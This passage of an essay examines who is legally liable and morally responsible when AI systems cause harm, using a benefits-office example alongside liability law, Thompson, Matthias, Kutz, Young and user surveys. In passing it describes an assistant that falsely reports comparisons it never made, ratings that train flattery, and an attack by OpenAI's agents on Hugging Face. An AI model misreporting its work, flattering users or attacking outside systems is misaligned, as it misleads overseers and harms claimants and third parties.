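A usage policy can shift losses to customers even if it doesn't say who pays for them. If a developer forbids customers to use its model for benefit decisions, it may be able to argue that a customer who did so broke the contract, or that the use was unintended under Colorado's law. If the developer knows that many customers ignore the rule and keeps selling to them, the policy shifts the legal risk without reducing the danger to people claiming benefits. Government buyers can sometimes write their own terms,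 but a small firm usually has to accept the developer's.

Insurance spreads a loss over many customers, and insurers can encourage care by charging careful companies less. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers indicated that good records of how a company manages risk could reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. But insurers can also withdraw cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies. Because these are optional, we can't infer from them how many companies have lost cover. An office whose policy has such an exclusion and whose vendor's liability is capped could bear nearly all of a large loss itself.

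### The software industry's case for duties based on role

*How Shared Responsibilities Keep AI Accountability Aligned With Innovation*, from the Business Software Alliance (BSA), argues that each company should answer for what it controls. BSA is a trade association whose members include developers that would face more lawsuits under strict liability. It prefers a duty of care that varies with the company's role. A developer would assess the risks in training a model, while a bank that uses the model to detect fraud would assess the risks of that use.

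BSA compares a developer to a company that sells eggs to a bakery, and argues that it would make no sense to hold the egg seller liable if the bakery undercooks its pies and customers fall ill. The two-party calculation supports part of this argument, because the deployer has no reason to spend $5,000 on checks if the developer must pay for everything.

But the bakery knows that eggs need cooking and can easily see whether it has cooked them. A benefits office may not know that its AI assistant sometimes reports making comparisons that it never made, and the office could check hundreds of files without finding out. Product liability also requires a defect, so an egg seller isn't liable merely because a customer used good eggs badly. In the United States, many claims about a product's design or warnings already depend on whether the manufacturer acted reasonably. The difference between the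 two systems is therefore smaller than BSA suggests.

Under a duty of care, the victim must also prove that somebody was careless. The developer may hold the records she needs, and if the developer and deployer both acted reasonably, she recovers nothing. BSA can reply that a specific list of duties makes it easier for victims and companies to prove whether a company complied. It praised Colorado's 2024 law for combining a duty of care with actions that would create a presumption of compliance. Because Colorado repealed that law before it took effect, nobody knows whether it would have made developers or deployers more careful.

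### The case for stricter liability for developers

The argument for strict liability is strongest when outsiders can't observe a developer's precautions. A court applying negligence has to decide which tests the developer should have run, whereas under strict liability the developer decides and pays for the harm if its tests miss a fault. This gives it a reason to look for faults that no customer or regulator would know to ask about.

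Kierans and colleagues defend broader duties for developers of the most advanced models by comparing these developers to nuclear power companies. A nuclear operator can be liable for harm that third parties cause if it failed to secure its plant. They infer that AI companies should keep clear responsibility for downstream harm, even when someone else misuses their systems. They also point out that some dangers arise inside the developer before any customer has the model. The July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is a later example, since no deployer or customer had a chance to prevent it.

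The nuclear comparison fits that kind of harm much better than it fits errors at a benefits office. Nuclear law concentrates liability on the company that operates the plant, not the one that built the reactor. A developer testing a model on its own computers is the operator, but once an office runs the model to process claims, the office resembles the operator at least as closely as the developer does. The comparison then gives little reason to make the developer pay for an error in the post room.

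Supporters of strict liability can answer that the developer need not bear the whole cost in the end. The law could let a victim claim full damages from the developer, and let the developer recover money from a deployer that failed to make reasonable checks. In the two-party example, this would make both parties take care, and the victim would be compensated. She also would not have to work out which company was at fault. But the developer would have to prove what happened inside thousands of offices, and might refuse to serve small offices as a result.

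Very large harms create a different problem, because a developer can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $1 billion could cause $100 billion of damage, the threat of liability covers only 1% of the loss. The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the industry's liability for an accident to the available insurance. This helps compensate victims quickly but does nothing to reduce damage above the limit.

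Kierans and colleagues suggest a similar bargain for AI, in which developers accept certification by a federal body in return for a cap on their liability. A low cap removes much of the financial reason to test, so the bargain would make people safer only if the certifiers could verify that developers had taken the precautions they claimed.

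## Whether users, buyers and evaluators are morally responsible

Whether someone deserves blame is a separate question from whether they are legally liable. A court can make a developer pay for a harm even if the developer did nothing wrong, and it will usually ignore a caseworker who noticed a mistake and said nothing. Blame is hard to assign for AI systems because many people contribute to what the systems do, and most contribute very little.

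### Many hands and the responsibility gap

When the assistant quotes the old income limit, the product company, the benefits office and the caseworker can each truthfully say that the error depended on other people's mistakes as well as their own. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

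In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) recounts that she identified it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without accepting liability for it. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programming errors, missing hardware safeguards and poor testing all contributed, so no single fault could explain the deaths.

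One response is to blame only the organisation. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, objects that this either treats all its members as equally guilty or excuses them all. He argues that the ordinary tests of individual responsibility still work in large organisations. Under these tests, a person is responsible for an outcome if she helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He accepts that an organisation can do far more harm than any of its members did individually, so some of the harm may still seem to be nobody's responsibility after everyone who deserves blame has received it.

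*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes a different problem, which arises when machines learn while in use. Under the usual rule, as Matthias presents it, the operator is responsible for what happens if a machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. A machine that learns while in use doesn't fit this rule. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The building's staff didn't command this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn, so Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be justly responsible.

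In a case of many hands, several people each have some knowledge and control, while in a responsibility gap nobody has enough of either. The late rulebook is clearly a case of many hands. The false notes about rent receipts look more like a gap, since nobody told the model to skip comparisons and the office could hardly have found out that it did.

But the gap is probably narrower than Matthias suggests. Most current chatbots' weights don't change during use, so the developer can at least test the version it releases. Matthias also allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without advertising its dangers. And Thompson argues that an executive can be responsible for a mistake she didn't foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. A developer that knows its models sometimes misreport their work can predict that a model will ignore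 some rent receipts, even if it can't predict which ones. A gap remains only for kinds of failure that nobody had reason to expect, and even then somebody can have a duty to stop the failure from happening again.

### Whether one small choice makes a difference

The problem of many hands also raises doubt about whether people who contribute very little are responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, it makes sense to blame a person for an event only if she could have influenced it. A customer with one subscription out of millions may reasonably doubt that she influences anything.

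One answer is that a small chance of a large effect can matter as much as a certain small effect. Suppose a vendor improves its error checks each time another 100,000 customers cancel, and each improvement prevents 500,000 wrong answers. A customer who cancels doesn't know where the count stands. In 99,999 of the 100,000 possible positions, her cancellation changes nothing. In the remaining one, it triggers the improvement. The expected effect of cancelling is therefore:

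(1/100,000) × 500,000 = 5 wrong answers prevented

This equals the average effect, since 100,000 cancellations together prevent 500,000 wrong answers, or five each. If preventing five wrong answers is worth more than the trouble of switching, she has a good reason to cancel even though her cancellation will almost certainly do nothing.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan gave a general version of this argument in 2011. In his example, a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25 and orders another crate after every 25th sale. A shopper who buys one chicken has a 1-in-25 chance of triggering an order for 25, so the expected effect of her purchase is one more chicken ordered. Kagan also argued that such triggers must exist wherever many acts together make a difference. If a thousand purchases together change the outcome, then at least one of them must change it when added to those before it.

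Mark Budolfson, another philosopher, replied that the average can be very different from the effect of one more purchase, because real supply chains contain slack. He describes a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. The man would print more only if he sold over 18,000. Someone who buys a shirt has almost no chance of causing him to print another, even though he prints, on average, more than one shirt for each one he sells.

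Slack can be added to the cancellation example. Suppose the vendor now acts only if cancellations reach 100,000 in a single month. The number of other people who cancel follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, here 5,000. The chance that one more cancellation is the decisive one is approximately:

P ≈ (1/(σ√(2π))) · e^(−(100,000 − μ)²/(2σ²))

| Other cancellations expected this month (μ) | Chance that one more is decisive | Expected wrong answers prevented |
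|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 1 in 37 million | 0.01 |
| 90,000 | 1 in 93,000 | 5.4 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 12,500 | 40 |

In the first row, the expected effect is several hundred times smaller than the average of five, as Budolfson would predict. In the last row it is eight times larger, because the total is likely to fall close to the threshold. Slack makes one person's choice matter less in ordinary months and more when a campaign is close to succeeding.

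The disagreement therefore depends largely on what the customer knows. If she has no idea how close the vendor is to changing course, she can reasonably use something like the average, provided she also allows for the chance that no number of cancellations would move it. If she thinks that chance is 90%, her estimate falls from five prevented errors to half of one. People who joined the QuitGPT boycott could not have made this calculation confidently, because they knew neither how many others were leaving nor how many departures would make OpenAI change course. The argument also applies more to some routes of influence than to others. There is less slack in ratings that train flattery, since each rating the developer uses shifts the reward model slightly. A state that negotiates a contract for dozens of governments may be able to change a vendor's behaviour by itself.

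The philosopher Julia Nefsky thinks a person can help without making a difference. She discusses Derek Parfit's case in which thousands of people can each pour a pint of water into a cart, to be shared among thousands of thirsty men. One pint gives each man too little to notice. Nefsky argues that pouring it in can still help to relieve their thirst, as long as the men might stay thirsty partly because too few people pour. Another pint is superfluous once there is enough water for everyone.

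On Nefsky's account, a customer who cancels helps a boycott if it could still fail because too few customers cancel. She doesn't help if the vendor has already agreed to the change, or if it would ignore any number of cancellations. This gives her a reason to act that does not depend on the odds in the table. It is less clear how strong that reason is, and how much she should give up for a contribution that nobody will notice.

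A related excuse for harmful acts is "If I don't do it, someone else will." Thompson points out that this is often true in organisations, where one official can easily replace another. But if it excuses one replaceable official, it excuses them all, and nobody is responsible. Suppose two managers approve the purchase of an unsafe assistant when either signature would have been enough. Neither signature made a difference, yet both managers helped to cause the purchase. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had there been no other act sufficient to produce the outcome. He also recommends describing outcomes narrowly. Perhaps nobody in the benefits office is responsible for "the harm done by the assistant", but one person may well be responsible for never asking the vendor for test results.

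### Complicity and social connection

Some philosophers think that responsibility doesn't depend on making a difference. Thousands of airmen took part in the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, and the city would have burned just as badly if any one of them had stayed behind. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that each was still accountable for what they did together, because each intentionally did his part.

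It matters whether people intend to take part in a joint project. A procurement officer who writes the tender, a manager who sets up the assistant and a product company's sales team may all be knowingly working to put the system into use. If they know that it will wrongly refuse food assistance to some households, they are accountable for those refusals under Kutz's principle, though not necessarily to the same degree. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe has no such joint project with the developer. Kutz treats harms from many people's uncoordinated behaviour, such as pollution from cars, as harder cases for his view, and most consumer use of AI is similarly uncoordinated.

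Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher, developed a different view in her work on clothing made in sweatshops. A shopper who buys a cheap shirt hasn't broken a law or intended to hurt anyone, but her purchase is part of the economic process that keeps factory workers in dangerous conditions. On Young's social connection model, everyone who contributes to such a process shares a responsibility to help change it. This responsibility is forward-looking and doesn't imply blame. People usually have to meet it by organising with others, since no one can reform an industry alone.

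Young proposed four grounds for deciding how much each person should do. This is how they might apply to an assistant that often misreads irregular income:

| Ground | What it means | Who has it in the benefits office example |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Ability to influence the process that causes the harm | The developer, the product company and the office's director |
| Privilege | Gaining from the process, and so being able to afford change | The companies that earn money from the assistant, and claimants with simple cases who get faster decisions |
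| Interest | Having something at stake in ending the harm | Claimants with irregular income |
| Collective ability | Belonging to a group that can already act together | The caseworkers' union, and associations of public buyers |

The third ground surprisingly gives victims a share of the responsibility. Young argued that victims often understand an injustice best, and that others may get the remedy wrong without them. This is easier to accept if responsibility means having a part in the solution, since it would be cruel to blame a claimant who has lost a month of food money for not organising a campaign.

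The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in her foreword to Young's posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), objected to separating duties so sharply from blame. She argued that a person who ignores a duty to help for years has eventually done something wrong. The objection seems right. A procurement officer who first hears of a fault today has a duty to try to correct it, and if she has done nothing by next year, the claimants can reasonably blame her.

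### Four people with different amounts of choice

These theories become easier to compare when applied to particular people.

| Person | Knowledge | Control | Alternatives | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user at home | Seldom knows what the developer does with her ratings | Her own use, ratings and subscription | Other assistants, usually at little cost | Convenience |
| Caseworker told to use the assistant | Sees errors in her own cases | The answers she has time to check | Can report faults, but may lose her job if she refuses to use it | Perhaps some saved time |
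| Purchasing officer | Can ask for test results, though the vendor may refuse | Selection criteria and contract terms | Another bidder, a trial, or no AI at all | Credit for a quick, cheap purchase |
| Evaluator | Knows what it tested and what it couldn't | Its own report, but seldom the release | Can qualify its findings or decline the work | Fees, access or reputation |

Ignorance excuses some of these people more than others. Thompson accepts it as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. A user at home has no particular reason to investigate how a company weights its reward signals. But asking about performance is part of the purchasing officer's job, so she isn't excused just because the vendor's form left the results blank. She has a much better excuse if she asked, the vendor refused to answer, and her superiors bought the system anyway.

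Thompson is also sceptical of officials who say they had no choice. He compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain didn't choose to face a storm, but he still decides what to do in it. A caseworker who receives 200 proposed closures a day can't check them all, and perhaps she can't safely refuse to use the assistant. She may still be able to tell her manager how many closures she approves without reading the file. She is responsible only for the options she really had, and less responsible if her office punishes people who complain. The manager who set the target had many more options.

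Benefiting from a system doesn't by itself make anyone blameworthy. A claimant does nothing wrong by getting a faster decision from an assistant that mistreats somebody else. But people who profit from a system are in a weak position to argue that they can't afford to correct it.

The theories disagree most about people who knew of a problem but couldn't have changed the result alone. Suppose the purchasing officer knows that an assistant handles irregular income badly. She signs the recommendation because the director has already decided to buy it and would ask someone else to sign if she refused. If only expected effects matter, her signature did almost no harm, though she may have missed a small chance to change the director's mind. Kutz would hold her accountable because she knowingly took part in the purchase. Young would care less about judging the signature than about what the officer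 does next, such as persuading other buyers to demand better results from the same vendor.

An evaluator can be in a similar position if the developer will release the model whatever the tests show. On Kutz's view, the evaluator's responsibility depends largely on what it set out to do. It shares in the launch if it knowingly lends its name to one it believes is dangerous, but an evaluator that takes the work to find faults and publishes the ones it finds is taking part in something quite different, even inside the same company. The expected effects also depend on who reads the report, since a candid one may stop a buyer from choosing the model even if it doesn't stop the developer from releasing it.

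The casual user has little moral responsibility on these accounts. Her expected effect is uncertain and often tiny, she has no joint project with the developer, and on Young's model her lack of power leaves her with a modest duty at most. A union official who has never used AI could have a substantial duty on Young's model, because her members already have a way of acting together. Under Kutz's principle she would have none, because she took no part in the deployment.

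### Whether sharing responsibility burdens the wrong people

Critics of shared responsibility worry that even a modest duty will end up as extra work for people who can't repair the system. There is some evidence that users already do a lot of this work. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, surveyed 411 AI users, 282 in Kenya and 129 in Nigeria. They use "alignment debt" to mean the burden on users when a system doesn't suit their language, knowledge needs or circumstances. They sorted people's complaints into four types:

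| Type of debt | Typical complaints | Share of the 385 people scored |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural and linguistic | Misunderstands accents or language; lacks cultural awareness | 51.9% |
| Infrastructural | Needs a stronger signal; takes too long to load | 43.1% |
| Epistemic | Gives wrong answers; doesn't list sources | 33.8% |
| Interaction | Hard to prompt | 14.0% |

Of all 411 participants, 84.6% said they checked the AI's answers elsewhere, most often with Google. People with epistemic complaints were more likely to check (91.5%, compared with 80.8% of the others). People with connection problems were slightly less likely to check, though that difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, the likely explanation is that checking also uses mobile data, so the people with the worst connections may be the least able to protect themselves from wrong answers.

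Oyemike and colleagues report that every person they scored had at least one type of debt. But they left out 26 people who had selected only a privacy concern or only "Other", so the result follows from how they chose the sample. They also describe a "dose-response" relationship in which people with more types of debt consulted more sources, but the correlation was weak (0.147) and only six people had all four types.

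The survey counts complaints rather than hours of work, so someone who once waited for a slow answer could score the same as someone whose assistant misunderstands her every day. It also had no comparison group in richer countries, so it can't show that Kenyans and Nigerians are burdened more than users there. However, the researchers recruited through social media and professional networks, and most participants were young and highly educated. People with less education or poorer connections could well have more trouble than these results suggest.

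Oyemike and colleagues want designers and platforms to take over much of this work. They object to treating poor prompting as a user's lack of skill, and would rather the system ask a short clarifying question. They also argue that the market may not deliver this. Companies have little commercial reason to build a mode that uses less data, because it would mainly help people in countries where each user brings in little revenue.

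*Co-Constructing Alignment* gives a similar warning, although it argues for giving users more say. Its 12 participants, recruited through academic networks, kept diaries of moments when an AI research assistant behaved in ways that didn't suit their work. One found that correcting the assistant took longer than drawing a figure herself would have. Another had no interest in learning prompting tricks, and several thought that declining to use the system was a legitimate response. The paper concludes that correcting the assistant should be optional, and that users should be able to walk away "without being made responsible for fixing systems they did not build". Twelve people can't represent users in general, but the study shows that even some highly educated users don't want to do this work.

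Human review can also hide the faults that make it necessary. Reviewers sometimes take the blame when an automated system fails. According to an article on AIhub, they also do the corrective work that prevents most failures, while the AI gets the credit. The caseworkers who checked the post room's tray caught nine of every ten mistaken closures, so a manager who looked only at the results would have seen one error a month and concluded that the assistant was reliable.

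#### The argument for fiduciary duties

Lange offers the most developed argument for placing duties on the company that controls an assistant. Lange argues that developers become fiduciaries when they design assistants that appear to act for their users and invite users to rely on that over months. A fiduciary must put someone else's interests first because that person depends on the fiduciary's judgement, as a trustee must for the beneficiary of a trust.

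He derives four duties from this. Loyalty forbids the developer to put its interest in keeping people engaged ahead of their well-being. Care requires it to look for harms that build up too slowly for users to notice, such as growing dependence on the assistant. Candour requires it to announce important changes in advance and give reasons for them. Good faith limits the grounds on which it may change an assistant that people already rely on, even if it sincerely believes the change is good for them.

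These duties are demanding. A trustee who invests a trust's money in her own business breaches her duty of loyalty even if the investment does well, and on Lange's view a developer with a similar conflict is in breach even if no user suffers. A developer that can neither remove such a conflict nor stop it from influencing its decisions must stop the activity. Not knowing about a pattern of harm is also no excuse if the developer could have detected it.

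The argument gives a good reason why a user's failure to notice a fault doesn't excuse the developer, which is that people need fiduciaries where they can't adequately protect themselves. But it covers only part of the benefits office case. Lange limits it to people who use an assistant voluntarily and leaves open what a developer owes someone whose employer makes her use one. The duties he describes are owed to users, so they don't directly protect a claimant who never uses the assistant. He also acknowledges long-standing objections to broader proposals of this kind, including the worry that calling companies fiduciaries could displace stronger regulation.

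### Why one person's duty need not reduce another's

Supporters of shared responsibility can accept nearly all of this and still reply that moral duties don't divide the way damages do. If a court assigns 60% of the fault to one party, only 40% remains for the other. But if a caseworker notices that the assistant is quoting last year's income limit, her duty to report it doesn't reduce the product company's duty to load the right rulebook.

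The same people can therefore ask more of both developers and buyers, as Oyemike and colleagues do. They ask designers to reduce the work that falls on users. They also want governments, before buying an AI service for schools or hospitals, to make vendors report how much checking, delay and data use to expect. A procurement officer who asked for those figures would take on a duty of her own and give the vendor a stronger reason to meet its duty.

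The reply is sound as moral philosophy, but organisations don't always act on it. A company that has told its users to check every answer may feel less pressure to improve the answers. Caseworkers who spend time correcting the assistant also have less time for claimants. An office that asks its staff to watch for faults needs to give them time to do it, somebody to report to, and protection if the report is unwelcome. Otherwise, staff take the blame for faults they have no real power to act on.

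To keep shared duties from being neglected, Thompson suggests naming particular people in advance and making them responsible for watching how an organisation works and correcting or reporting its defects. If they fail, everyone knows whom to blame, even if many people contributed to the eventual disaster. These overseers need to be both independent and well informed. Thompson admits that these requirements can conflict, because people often learn most about an organisation by working closely with it. Evaluators inside AI companies face the same conflict.

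Investigators also have to be willing to name the people at fault. Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deliberately not blaming individuals. One of its chairs later said that a list of culprits would have "blown the commission apart". Avoiding blame may have been politically wise, but Thompson thinks it left future decision-makers with poorer guidance about which choices had gone wrong.

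The benefits office could have one official receive every report about the assistant, and give her the authority to suspend it and a deadline for answering. A caseworker who reports that the assistant is quoting the old income limit has then done what can reasonably be expected of him. If the assistant is still quoting that limit a month later, the official has to explain what she did with the report, and the product company has to explain why it hasn't loaded the new rulebook.
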